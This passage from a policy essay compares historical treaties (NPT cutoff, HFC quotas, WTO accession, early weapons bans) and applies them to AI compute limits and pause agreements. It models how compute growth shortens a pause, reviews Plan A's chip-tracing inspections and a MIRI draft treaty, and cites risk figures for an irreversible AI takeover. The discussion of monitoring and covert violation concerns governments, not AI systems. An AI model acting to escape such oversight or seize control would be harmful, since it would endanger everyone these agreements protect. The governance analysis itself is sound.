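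The companies were competing for shares of China's HFC quota, and there is no sign that the government told them to build to strengthen its bargaining position. China even froze new capacity for five common HFCs in January 2022, two years before the treaty required a freeze, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. By then two of the three baseline years had passed. In the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*, campaigners warn that the resulting cap leaves China room to increase its emissions.

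### The nuclear cut-off date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 with a cutoff date that had already passed. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, gives the history of this clause in a book published in English by the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The Soviet Union and the United States first proposed the cutoff date in a draft of 24 August 1967, nearly eight months after that date had passed. They wanted to prevent a country that built a bomb later from joining the privileged group. Because the date had already passed, no government could rush to test a weapon in order to qualify, the way the refrigerant companies could rush to build plants.

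The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before 1967. Five countries qualified. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain backed the treaty from the start, but France and China qualified even though they refused to join until the 1990s. A country could therefore gain this status by testing a bomb early enough, without accepting any of the treaty's duties.

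India, which had not tested a nuclear weapon, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as did Pakistan and Israel. In IDSA's *NPT@50* (2020), A. Vinod Kumar uses Indian government papers from April 1968 to show that officials had decided against signing before the final debate at the United Nations. They told their delegation to keep criticising the treaty as unfair, but not to lead any attempt to delay it or to propose changes that India might then have to accept. Kumar gives several reasons for the decision. Because of the treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states, India could join only by giving up the option of a bomb. It was also worried by China's tests and doubted the security guarantees on offer.

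India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade as a result. The countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with it again in September 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. India still did not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, as Weiss explains in *India and the NPT*. But 34 years after its test, it had obtained much of what that status would have given it.

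The date's effect on countries that did sign is much harder to establish. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. But Carl Robichaud argues in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty was at first "more signal than barrier", and attributes much of the restraint to American and Soviet pressure on allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions and a growing norm against the bomb. Some governments also disliked promising so early. Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing how the region would develop, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

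The treaty's cutoff date clearly removed one reward for building a bomb. South Africa later made six nuclear weapons without testing them, then dismantled them and joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state. Its weapons had earned it no special status. A cutoff date set in the past prevents a race to qualify, but countries that missed it have less reason to join.

### Joining the World Trade Organization late

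Late joiners can face worse terms even when an organisation is open to them. The World Trade Organization began in 1995, and countries that were not founding members join on terms they negotiate with it. In practice, the existing members ask the applicant to lower its trade barriers and promise little in return beyond membership. They already trade with one another under the rules, so waiting does them little harm.

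China asked to rejoin the trading system in 1986 and became a member in December 2001. It agreed to cap its tariffs at an average of about 10%. The average caps for Brazil and India, both founding members, are about 30% and 50%, although both countries usually charge much less. China also gave up most taxes on exports, which founding members may generally impose, and for twelve years it let other members use a special procedure to restrict surges of Chinese goods. When it later taxed exports of raw materials and rare earths, it lost cases in 2012 and 2014, partly because of its entry terms.

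China's larger concessions are consistent with latecomers having less leverage, but China was also an unusual applicant. Its size and its state-owned companies alarmed other members, who might have demanded as much in 1995. Some Chinese leaders wanted strict terms to force through reforms at home. A country that lowers its tariffs also gets cheaper imports, so the concessions were not pure losses. The comparison therefore does not measure how much of the difference came from being late.

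### Computing power before a possible limit

Nobody has documented a government building AI data centres to gain leverage in future talks. Companies have commercial reasons to build them, and the United States and China have not agreed to negotiate limits on compute, so a government has little reason yet to build them to secure a larger quota. What follows is inference from the climate models and the HFC case.

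If limits became likely, the choice of baseline would affect how much countries built beforehand. Suppose the two governments announced in 2027 that each country could keep 80% of the compute it had at the end of 2028. A country that built 10 extra units by then could keep eight of them for as long as the agreement lasted. Companies that expected to receive the quotas would probably rush to finish data centres, as the refrigerant makers did. A baseline that used forecasts could encourage companies to announce more projects, including some that nobody would otherwise have built.

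Basing limits on the compute each country held at a past date would remove the incentive to build more before an agreement, but it would also preserve the existing gap, which favours the United States. China would have much the same reason to refuse as India had to reject the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. An equal ceiling would avoid rewarding the country with more compute, but the United States would have to give up far more capacity to meet it. The governments could compromise, for example by allowing the country with less compute to grow up to a fixed level, but they would have to set that level before either knew how much the other was building.

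Governments could agree on a cutoff date first and set the limit later. Announcing that any future limit will ignore compute built after today would resemble the interim agreement that Beccherle and Tirole recommend. Governments would give up little by announcing this, but they could also easily abandon it. A government that kept building would have more compute when the talks began, and could insist on a new date. The Soviet Union and the United States could make the 1967 cutoff in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold because they both benefited from it and wrote the draft together. Governments would also need reliable records of who had which chips on the chosen date.

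Even without a baseline, more compute could improve a country's terms by making its rival more afraid of a breakdown in talks. In Beccherle and Tirole's climate model, a region that commits itself to polluting more leads the other to pollute less, but a country that sees its rival building data centres may well build more of its own. If so, the attempt to make a breakdown worse for the rival would backfire, and the build-up would be more wasteful than in the example where both countries ended up with 4.1.

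The hold-up problem could affect safety work too. If one government has already made its companies install equipment that lets inspectors check what their chips are doing, accepting inspections would be little extra burden for it. Other governments could then ask it to accept more of them, as Poland asked Denmark to cut more. A government that expects this might wait for a deal before requiring the equipment. It could protect itself by making the work count towards its obligations under any later agreement.

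### What smaller states can still obtain

Beccherle and Tirole find that, for pollution, even small countries have a reason for brinkmanship, although they win little of the gain from any deal. Suppose each unit of pollution does 1 unit of damage to every country. With two equal countries, each has half the bargaining power and harms one other country, so its incentive is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With a hundred equal countries, each has 1% of the bargaining power but harms 99 others, so its incentive is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99.

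This argument applies poorly to AI. A small country emits some greenhouse gas whatever it does, but most small countries have no frontier AI that would worry others. Some do have electricity, land and a willingness to host other countries' data centres. Chinese companies have already used Nvidia chips abroad, which shows that host countries can weaken another government's controls. A host country could therefore ask for something, such as access to the computing power on its territory, in return for enforcing a limit. It would have more to offer before the large powers found another way to control the chips.

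Smaller states also have some influence over how an agreement works, though in the nuclear negotiations they failed to get a firm limit on the great powers. According to Timerbaev, Mexico obtained an article protecting the right of regions to ban nuclear weapons altogether. Sweden wrote the compromise that allowed a review conference every five years, and smaller states later used these conferences to press the nuclear powers to disarm. Romania won a rule that an amendment would bind only the countries that ratified it. But when Romania asked for concrete steps towards nuclear disarmament within five years, the Soviet Union refused, and the treaty contains no such deadline.

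States are in a similar position at the United Nations now. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. According to an opinion piece in UN Today, written shortly before the Dialogue's first meeting, scheduled for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva, a binding global regime is unlikely soon, and common standards for testing AI and shared ways of reporting incidents are more realistic.

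Smaller states could still obtain something on these matters. Through the Dialogue, they can ask for incident reports that every member can read, help with testing AI systems in their own languages, and a fixed date for reviewing whatever governments agree. The panel can give them technical advice that does not come from an American or Chinese company. None of this would stop the United States or China from building a dangerous system, but it could matter if the two later negotiate limits and look for existing definitions and procedures to use, as the nuclear negotiators did. When those negotiators were stuck over who should inspect western Europe's reactors, Soviet diplomats found a way forward in a treaty Latin American countries had already signed.

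## How compute growth shortens the life of a pause agreement

Countries can keep adding computing power after they reach an agreement. Two of the most detailed proposals for pausing frontier AI would restrict the training of stronger models but let chip factories keep running. Every new chip would then make the agreement quicker to break.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause between two rival countries could last under these conditions. In the model, the pause's length depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a secret violation and act before the violator's gain becomes decisive.

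### How a six-month lead can last twelve

Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader halts, the follower's progress each month is a + δ × G. Here a is its own research, G is the remaining gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. The follower's catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt before the follower draws level, is:

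T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G0 / a

G0 is the gap at the moment of the halt, and u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at that moment.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind, so it has been advancing by 16.7 points a month. If diffusion supplies 13.3 of those points and the follower's own research supplies 3.4, then δ is 0.133, u is 3.9, and T is ln(4.9) / 0.133, or 12 months. The follower closes 69 points in the first six months, but by then it has slowed to 7.5 points a month, so it needs another six months to close the last 31. A follower that advanced by 16.7 points a month through its own research alone would not slow down, and would catch up in six months.

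However, the twelve-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan takes both it and the lead from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and calculates that diffusion would have to supply about 80% of the follower's progress for the two to be consistent. Nobody has measured that share. If the lead were four months and the catch-up time still twelve, the share would have to be 94%. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, are less optimistic. They think a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

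### What monitoring has to achieve

A long catch-up time helps only if the leader notices the violation. Gan therefore adds a game in which each government decides whether to pause or advance, with these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both countries pause.
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other country does not respond.
- 1.0 if both race.
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Gan builds these numbers from simpler ones. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over AI's strategic benefits at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side breaks away. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and developing AI subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakaway is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

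Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a violation in time can restart its own programme, which returns both to the race. It prefers the 1.0 from racing to the 0.6 from waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

If p is the chance of discovery in time, a secret advance pays 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p on average. That is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating once p reaches 32%. The chance of discovery depends on the intensity of monitoring, m, measured in findings per month, and on the length of the response window, w:

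p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

For p to reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383.

Both governments also have to accept the monitoring, which Gan assumes lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months on average. The shortest response window that satisfies both limits is 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a violation would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

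This standard is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds, but it would not stop most violations. A secret advance would still have a 68% chance of success. Even if both countries accepted the most monitoring they would tolerate, and the window was a full twelve months, that chance would be 51%. Reducing it to 10% would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. Anyone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that one successful violation could lead to human extinction should find this deterrence far too weak.

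### Why the time to respond shrinks

The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, but Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so each year of the pause doubles the speed at which a secret programme could work.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
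|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring to keep the pause. Their preference changes because the follower could now catch up faster if it chose to, even though neither country has cheated and a comparison of their best models would show no change.

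The short life of the agreement matters because longer pauses reduce the chance of catastrophe more in Gan's simulations. A 12-month mutual pause cuts it from 80% to 27%, and a 36-month pause cuts it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country whose AI matches top human experts can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If it cannot, even a 24-month pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79%.

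The date depends heavily on the inputs. At half the monitoring cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement holds through month 31.8. It does not fail at that point, because the pause is due to end at month 36 and a violator could no longer catch up before then. At double the cost, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, more than they have on the first day, so no agreement can begin.

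If both countries also do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. In Gan's illustration, the research reduces the risk of catastrophe under the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation worth more to both countries and a secret advance less tempting.

Each month the leader needs to restart its programme after discovering a violation shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement lasts until month 14.8 if the restart takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Governments could keep teams and equipment ready for a restart, but the same preparations would help a country that wanted to cheat.

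### When the rivals are close

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no agreement could start at Gan's baseline cost. An agreement could start at half that cost, because the catch-up time would then need to be only 3.45 months.

If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. How long a pause can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is twelve months of full-speed progress, the pause can last until month 12.4. If it is nine months, the limit is month 5.7, and if it is six, a pause cannot start.

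If diffusion still supplied 80% of China's progress, the three-month American lead in released models would give a catch-up time of about six months, which is already too short under Gan's baseline values. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the catch-up time. A close race makes a pause harder to police, though it also makes an agreement to share power easier to reach, according to Forethought's numbers.

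### What the dates assume

Gan says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The direction of the result rests on much weaker assumptions, because catch-up time has to fall if the gap stays fixed while a potential violator's research capacity grows.

Gan derives the time the leader has to respond to the follower, but assumes that the follower has twelve months to respond to the leader. A leader that cheated would also benefit from growing compute. If twelve months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

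In the main example, falling behind during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the level of top human experts first, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable regardless of the final result, perhaps because the follower could use it against the leader before then.

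The risks in the game are also much lower than those in the scenario behind it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, a number it offers "for the sake of example". When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate a violation than restart development. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is then sustainable until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but there is so little to gain from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately. Higher risk can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce as well as more valuable.

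Gan solves the game separately at each review date and so leaves out how governments would behave in month 12 if they expected the pause to collapse in month 19. Powell's work on shifting power suggests that one of them might break the agreement early. But the prospect of many future renewals could make them more cooperative. Gan also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a major reason arms control is rare.

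### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which presents a plan for a much longer pause as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence to 2040. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and allow AI to advance under a ceiling that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as the top human experts, and resume in 2040.

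Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how enforcement would work. The two governments would supervise the few companies that make advanced chips and trace existing chips through customer records. They would then move the chips to data centres that both could inspect. The project expects to find 98.5% of them.

Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. Extending Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after three years and about one month after five. For the agreement to last five years, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes. Plan A also pauses at a higher level of capability than Gan's example does. AI would speed up research more at that level, so a violation could take even less time.

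However, compute growth does little to help a secret project under Plan A if the inspections work as planned. In Gan's model, the secret programme grows along with the country's total compute. Under Plan A, new chips go straight to inspected data centres, so a secret project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. The AI Futures Project estimates that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

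The growing stock of compute helps a country that openly abandons the agreement and takes over the data centres on its territory. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, calls this stock "dry tinder" and warns that it could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. The co-author still favours building it, because governments can guard chips more easily than algorithms and developers with spare compute can use safer but less efficient methods.

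As a remedy, the plan would put each country's new data centres within easy reach of the other, with the United States building in Mongolia and China in Canada. Neither could defend its sites for long, but each could destroy its own as it left, and both would then fall back on an agreed reserve of compute. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement. But both governments would have to place enormously valuable assets beside a rival and trust that the demolition would work, which they may find harder to accept than the pause itself.

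The project does not expect the agreement to be safe. One co-author puts the chance that a slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years at about 50%. If the risk is constant over time, that means a 29% chance over a five-year pause. Another co-author puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement at around 20%. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with Gan's point that an agreement can fail without anyone cheating.

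Friedman similarly argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help establish whether a country has broken a rule, but cannot give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule as relative power changes. In Gan's table, for example, the two governments could still deter cheating in month 24 but would no longer consider it worthwhile. Plan A tries to keep the countries level by raising the ceiling for both at once. This gives neither much reason to feel it is losing, but it also leaves them with the short response windows of close rivals.

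The pause could also last beyond 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A allows it to continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. An open-ended pause lacks one protection in Gan's example, where violating the pause near its end is pointless because the other country is about to restart anyway.

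### A treaty with thresholds that wear away

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt that could last for decades. Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That is slightly below the amount used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would not.

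A fixed limit on training computation becomes looser as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations could match one that takes 10^24 today. Developers could then train, without permission, models as capable as those the treaty prohibited when governments signed it. Single discoveries can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

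The treaty would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. It would also let governments revise the thresholds. If delay would endanger security, the head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately, but only for thirty days. To keep the change longer, the head would need approval from an executive council, which would at first include only the United States and China, and either country could veto it.

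This arrangement gives leverage to whichever country wants looser limits. If the council cannot agree, the old threshold returns, and that threshold permits more capable models every year. A country that wants to go faster can refuse to tighten it, or demand something in return for its consent.

Negotiators could reverse this by having the threshold fall each year to a third of its previous level unless both countries voted to keep it. The country that wanted looser limits would then need the other's consent. Both might accept such a rule more readily at the start, before they knew which of them would want to go faster. The automatic cuts could be too strict if the research restrictions worked well, but the two countries could agree to suspend the cuts.

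The treaty would also let factories keep making AI chips, as long as inspectors could track each one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a country with so many chips might build superintelligence before others could stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can continue using existing AI, and they are optimistic that good verification and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

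In Gan's game, governments answer a violation by racing, which is a weak threat from a country that thinks racing leads to extinction. The treaty's members would instead start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disable the violator's data centres. The treaty would gather chips into declared sites partly to make that easier. A government that fears extinction could carry out this threat without building superintelligence itself, though it would risk a war. It would still have to act before the violator finished building it, so the growing stock of chips would leave it less time to respond.

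### Whether a cap on compute would help

In Gan's proof, catch-up time falls because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. If compute stopped growing on the day the pause began, catch-up time under Gan's equations would stay at about 15 months. It would start above twelve months because a violator could not add chips while catching up. With the other assumptions unchanged, the pause could then last indefinitely.

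But better algorithms have much the same effect as more chips. Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to a threefold rise in compute. If outside research continued at that rate and a violator could use the results, a compute cap would extend Gan's agreement only from month 18.9 to about month 25. A cap would therefore also need limits on research, which are harder to check because researchers can work on algorithms without a large data centre.

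A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* is more hopeful about restricting chips alone, and proposes a variant, "Plan A*", that would severely limit the supply of compute but let algorithms improve. The commenter thinks this could keep anyone from building superintelligence for 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, but the two governments might lose their reason to honour the agreement much sooner.

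A cap on total compute would have mixed effects on the danger from hidden chips. If a country hides 1.5% of the world's compute, its hidden share stays at 1.5% under a cap but falls to about 0.0015% if the total doubles every six months for five years. The larger share could matter a great deal in a contest for power. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which would be the same in both cases. A cap would make inspections easier, because as the total grows, inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of all chips to rule out a secret project of a given size.

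Any cap on compute would bring a dispute over baselines, and it could also come too late. If the two governments let compute grow for the first two years of a pause and then froze it, catch-up time would settle at about 6.6 months, slightly less than the 6.89 months that Gan's agreement requires.

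## Bans agreed before a technology is in use

A cap on compute would restrict chips that companies and armies already rely on. Governments can avoid that difficulty by banning a technology before anyone depends on it. They have tried this several times since 1899, with mixed results.

### Why an early ban might be easier

Before a weapon exists, no army has trained with it and no manufacturer employs people to make it. A government that accepts a ban at this stage gives up only a potential weapon, and it may doubt that the weapon would work at all. In an excerpt in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that states may not want to risk an arms race over a weapon of uncertain value.

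The rival explanation is that these bans succeed only when no one strongly wants the weapon. If so, acting early would do little to restrain a technology that armies are eager to have.

Each explanation can be right about different weapons. Suppose an arms race over a new weapon would cost each of two countries 3, and a ban would prevent the race. A country that accepts the ban gives up whatever the weapon is worth to it. If its army already depends on the weapon, it must also spend 2 on a replacement. It will therefore accept a ban before the weapon is in use if the weapon is worth less than 3 to it, but afterwards only if the weapon is worth less than 1. Acting early makes a difference only for weapons worth between 1 and 3, because the countries would ban a less valuable weapon even after it was in use and would not ban a more valuable one at any time. Both countries must accept the ban,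 so the outcome depends on the one that values the weapon more.

Acting early also has a drawback. Scharre points out that states often do not understand how terrible a weapon is until they see it on the battlefield, so they may underestimate what a ban would spare them. In 1899, states agreed to ban gas shells, which no army had yet used on a large scale, but the ban did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War. Horror at those attacks helped produce the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

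### Five bans compared

| Agreement | Was the technology in use? | Who gave up something they valued? | How could others check? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration on projectiles from balloons, 1899 | Hardly at all | Almost nobody | No inspections | Until it lapsed after five years |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | A few military expeditions | Nobody gave up much | Inspections of any station at any time | Yes |
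| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Nobody gave up much | Each country's own intelligence | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Several countries had programmes | The United States, which destroyed its stockpile | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Close to it | The United States and China, to a limited extent | No inspections | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

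The Hague conference of 1899 banned the use in war of poison gas, bombs dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand or flatten in the body (Trager 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*). The balloon ban was the most tentative. Delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons could not yet hit a target reliably, but that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten a war.

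Airships and aeroplanes had flown by the time governments renewed the declaration in 1907, and France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. The new declaration applied only to wars in which every country involved had signed it, so it had no legal force in the First World War. The short term had made the original ban easier to accept, which is consistent with Fearon's argument about long agreements. It also let governments drop the ban without breaking a promise, just as the ban would have begun to keep them from using a practical weapon.

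The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer. It prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent, as well as nuclear explosions. Antarctica had seen some military activity before the treaty was signed in 1959. The US Navy took several thousand men there for an exercise in 1946–47, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party. But none of the twelve original signatories depended on the continent for its defence, and the seven that claimed territory there did not have to renounce their claims. The signatories could also accept inspections easily, because foreign observers would learn few military secrets at research stations there.

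The treaty's review provision let any voting member call a conference on its operation from 1991, thirty years after it took effect. If the conference approved changes that did not come into force within two years, members could leave. No country has called the conference, although the date could have led countries to compete for position. In 1991 the members signed a ban on mining instead. The Antarctic Treaty has held up better than the balloon declaration partly because it continues unless someone acts to reopen it, whereas the declaration ended unless governments renewed it. Nobody has yet found anything in Antarctica valuable enough to test that protection, as aircraft tested the declaration.

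The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military bases from the moon. It leaves countries free to use military satellites and to fire nuclear missiles through space, so the superpowers had little reason to object. They also had little need for inspectors, since American intelligence thought in 1966 that the Soviet Union could hardly hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. If Russia put such a weapon in orbit, it would be the first serious test of the ban in decades.

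The Biological Weapons Convention was agreed when its technology was further along than in the other four cases. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had a stockpile, which it destroyed after President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Trager argues that the convention has still been useful, because it has made biological weapons so disreputable that a scientist could not admit to working on them, though nobody can say how many countries would have built them without it.

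The laser protocol, which bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, is the best evidence that acting early can work. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale, and the US Army was preparing to buy a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon that October, the same month governments adopted the protocol. If governments had waited a few more years, armies might have owned thousands of these weapons. Still, neither country gave up anything central to its defence, and both kept lasers for measuring range and guiding bombs.

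Scharre attributes the success of bans like this one partly to their wording. The protocol defines the banned lasers by their purpose, not by a maximum power that better technology would soon make meaningless. Rules about purpose last longer, but they are harder to check, because the same beam can dazzle a soldier briefly or blind them for life. A ban on AI "designed to" deceive people or attack power grids would also last longer but be harder to check.

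### Weapons with a substitute

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case in which major powers had restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller countries have accepted such limits, as most did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could often rely on a great power to protect them, while great powers have no such protector.

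Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the biological and space treaties only look like exceptions. They quote British analysts who thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect" alongside the hydrogen bomb. Countries with nuclear weapons therefore lost little by giving up biological ones, and a ban kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction from poorer states. The signatories did not think they could verify compliance with the convention, but they signed because a violation would not have threatened their survival.

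The space treaty bans deploying weapons but lets countries develop them, so if one country put a nuclear weapon in orbit, its rival could respond in kind much faster than if it had to start its research from nothing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also fits the argument. It limited missile defences that would hardly have changed the balance of power at the time, and the United States left it in 2002, once such defences looked more practical.

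One weakness of this argument is that almost every weapon has some substitute. In 1922, the leading naval powers agreed to limit battleships, then the most prized ships in any fleet. They still had cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers, and went on to build more of them, so one could count these as substitutes. But if a partial substitute is enough, the argument can explain nearly every treaty. A more useful test is whether a country that kept to a treaty could recover after discovering that a rival had broken it. Battleships pass this test because they took years to build and were hard to hide, and biological weapons passed it for any country with a nuclear deterrent.

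Frontier AI might fail this test, because there could be only months to respond. However, people can substitute for AI in some uses. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries gave up little, because officers and presidents, not machines, already made those decisions. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to know whether limits with inspections, a non-proliferation treaty or an international monopoly would suit advanced AI best.

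### Telling military from civilian uses

A ban that everyone wants can still fail if nobody can check compliance. Most military technologies have civilian versions, which makes checking harder. Inspectors need closer access if the two versions look alike. If armies and industries use the technology widely, an inspection for one weapon also reveals other weapons and trade secrets that the hosts want to protect.

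Governments can often agree to limit a technology when its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, or when it is so widespread that inspections would expose other secrets. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but it is separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so an inspector learns little else there. Navies and merchants use ships everywhere, but a battleship looks nothing like a freighter, so the naval treaty of 1922 needed no inspectors. The record is much worse for technologies with both difficulties, such as cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and today's spacecraft. Apart from the early limits on weapons in space, the only arms control treaty that substantially covers any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

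A technology can become easier or harder to check over time. Long-range missiles became easier to check, and waiting made a deal possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket were distinct, with missiles in underground silos and larger space rockets launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

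Waiting made a ban on weapons against satellites harder to verify. In the early 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and scientific ones looked different from military ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was agreed while activity in space was still easy to monitor. By the late 1970s armies and companies used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. During their discussions, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban, and that letting inspectors examine its satellites would reveal too much.

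AI is likely to resemble the satellites of the 1980s. The same model can plan a delivery route or an air raid, and an inspector might have to examine its code and training to tell which it was built for. Armies and companies are also using AI in more of their work each year, so an inspection will reveal more about that work later than it would now. This is a reason to agree on limits soon, even though some already depend on AI. This reason applies less to limits on compute, because large data centres are easier to find than software.

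Governments could also restrict how countries use AI instead of what they possess. A rule against cyberattacks on hospitals, for instance, doesn't require inspecting anyone's models, but other countries can respond only after the damage is done.

### Treaties that nobody signed

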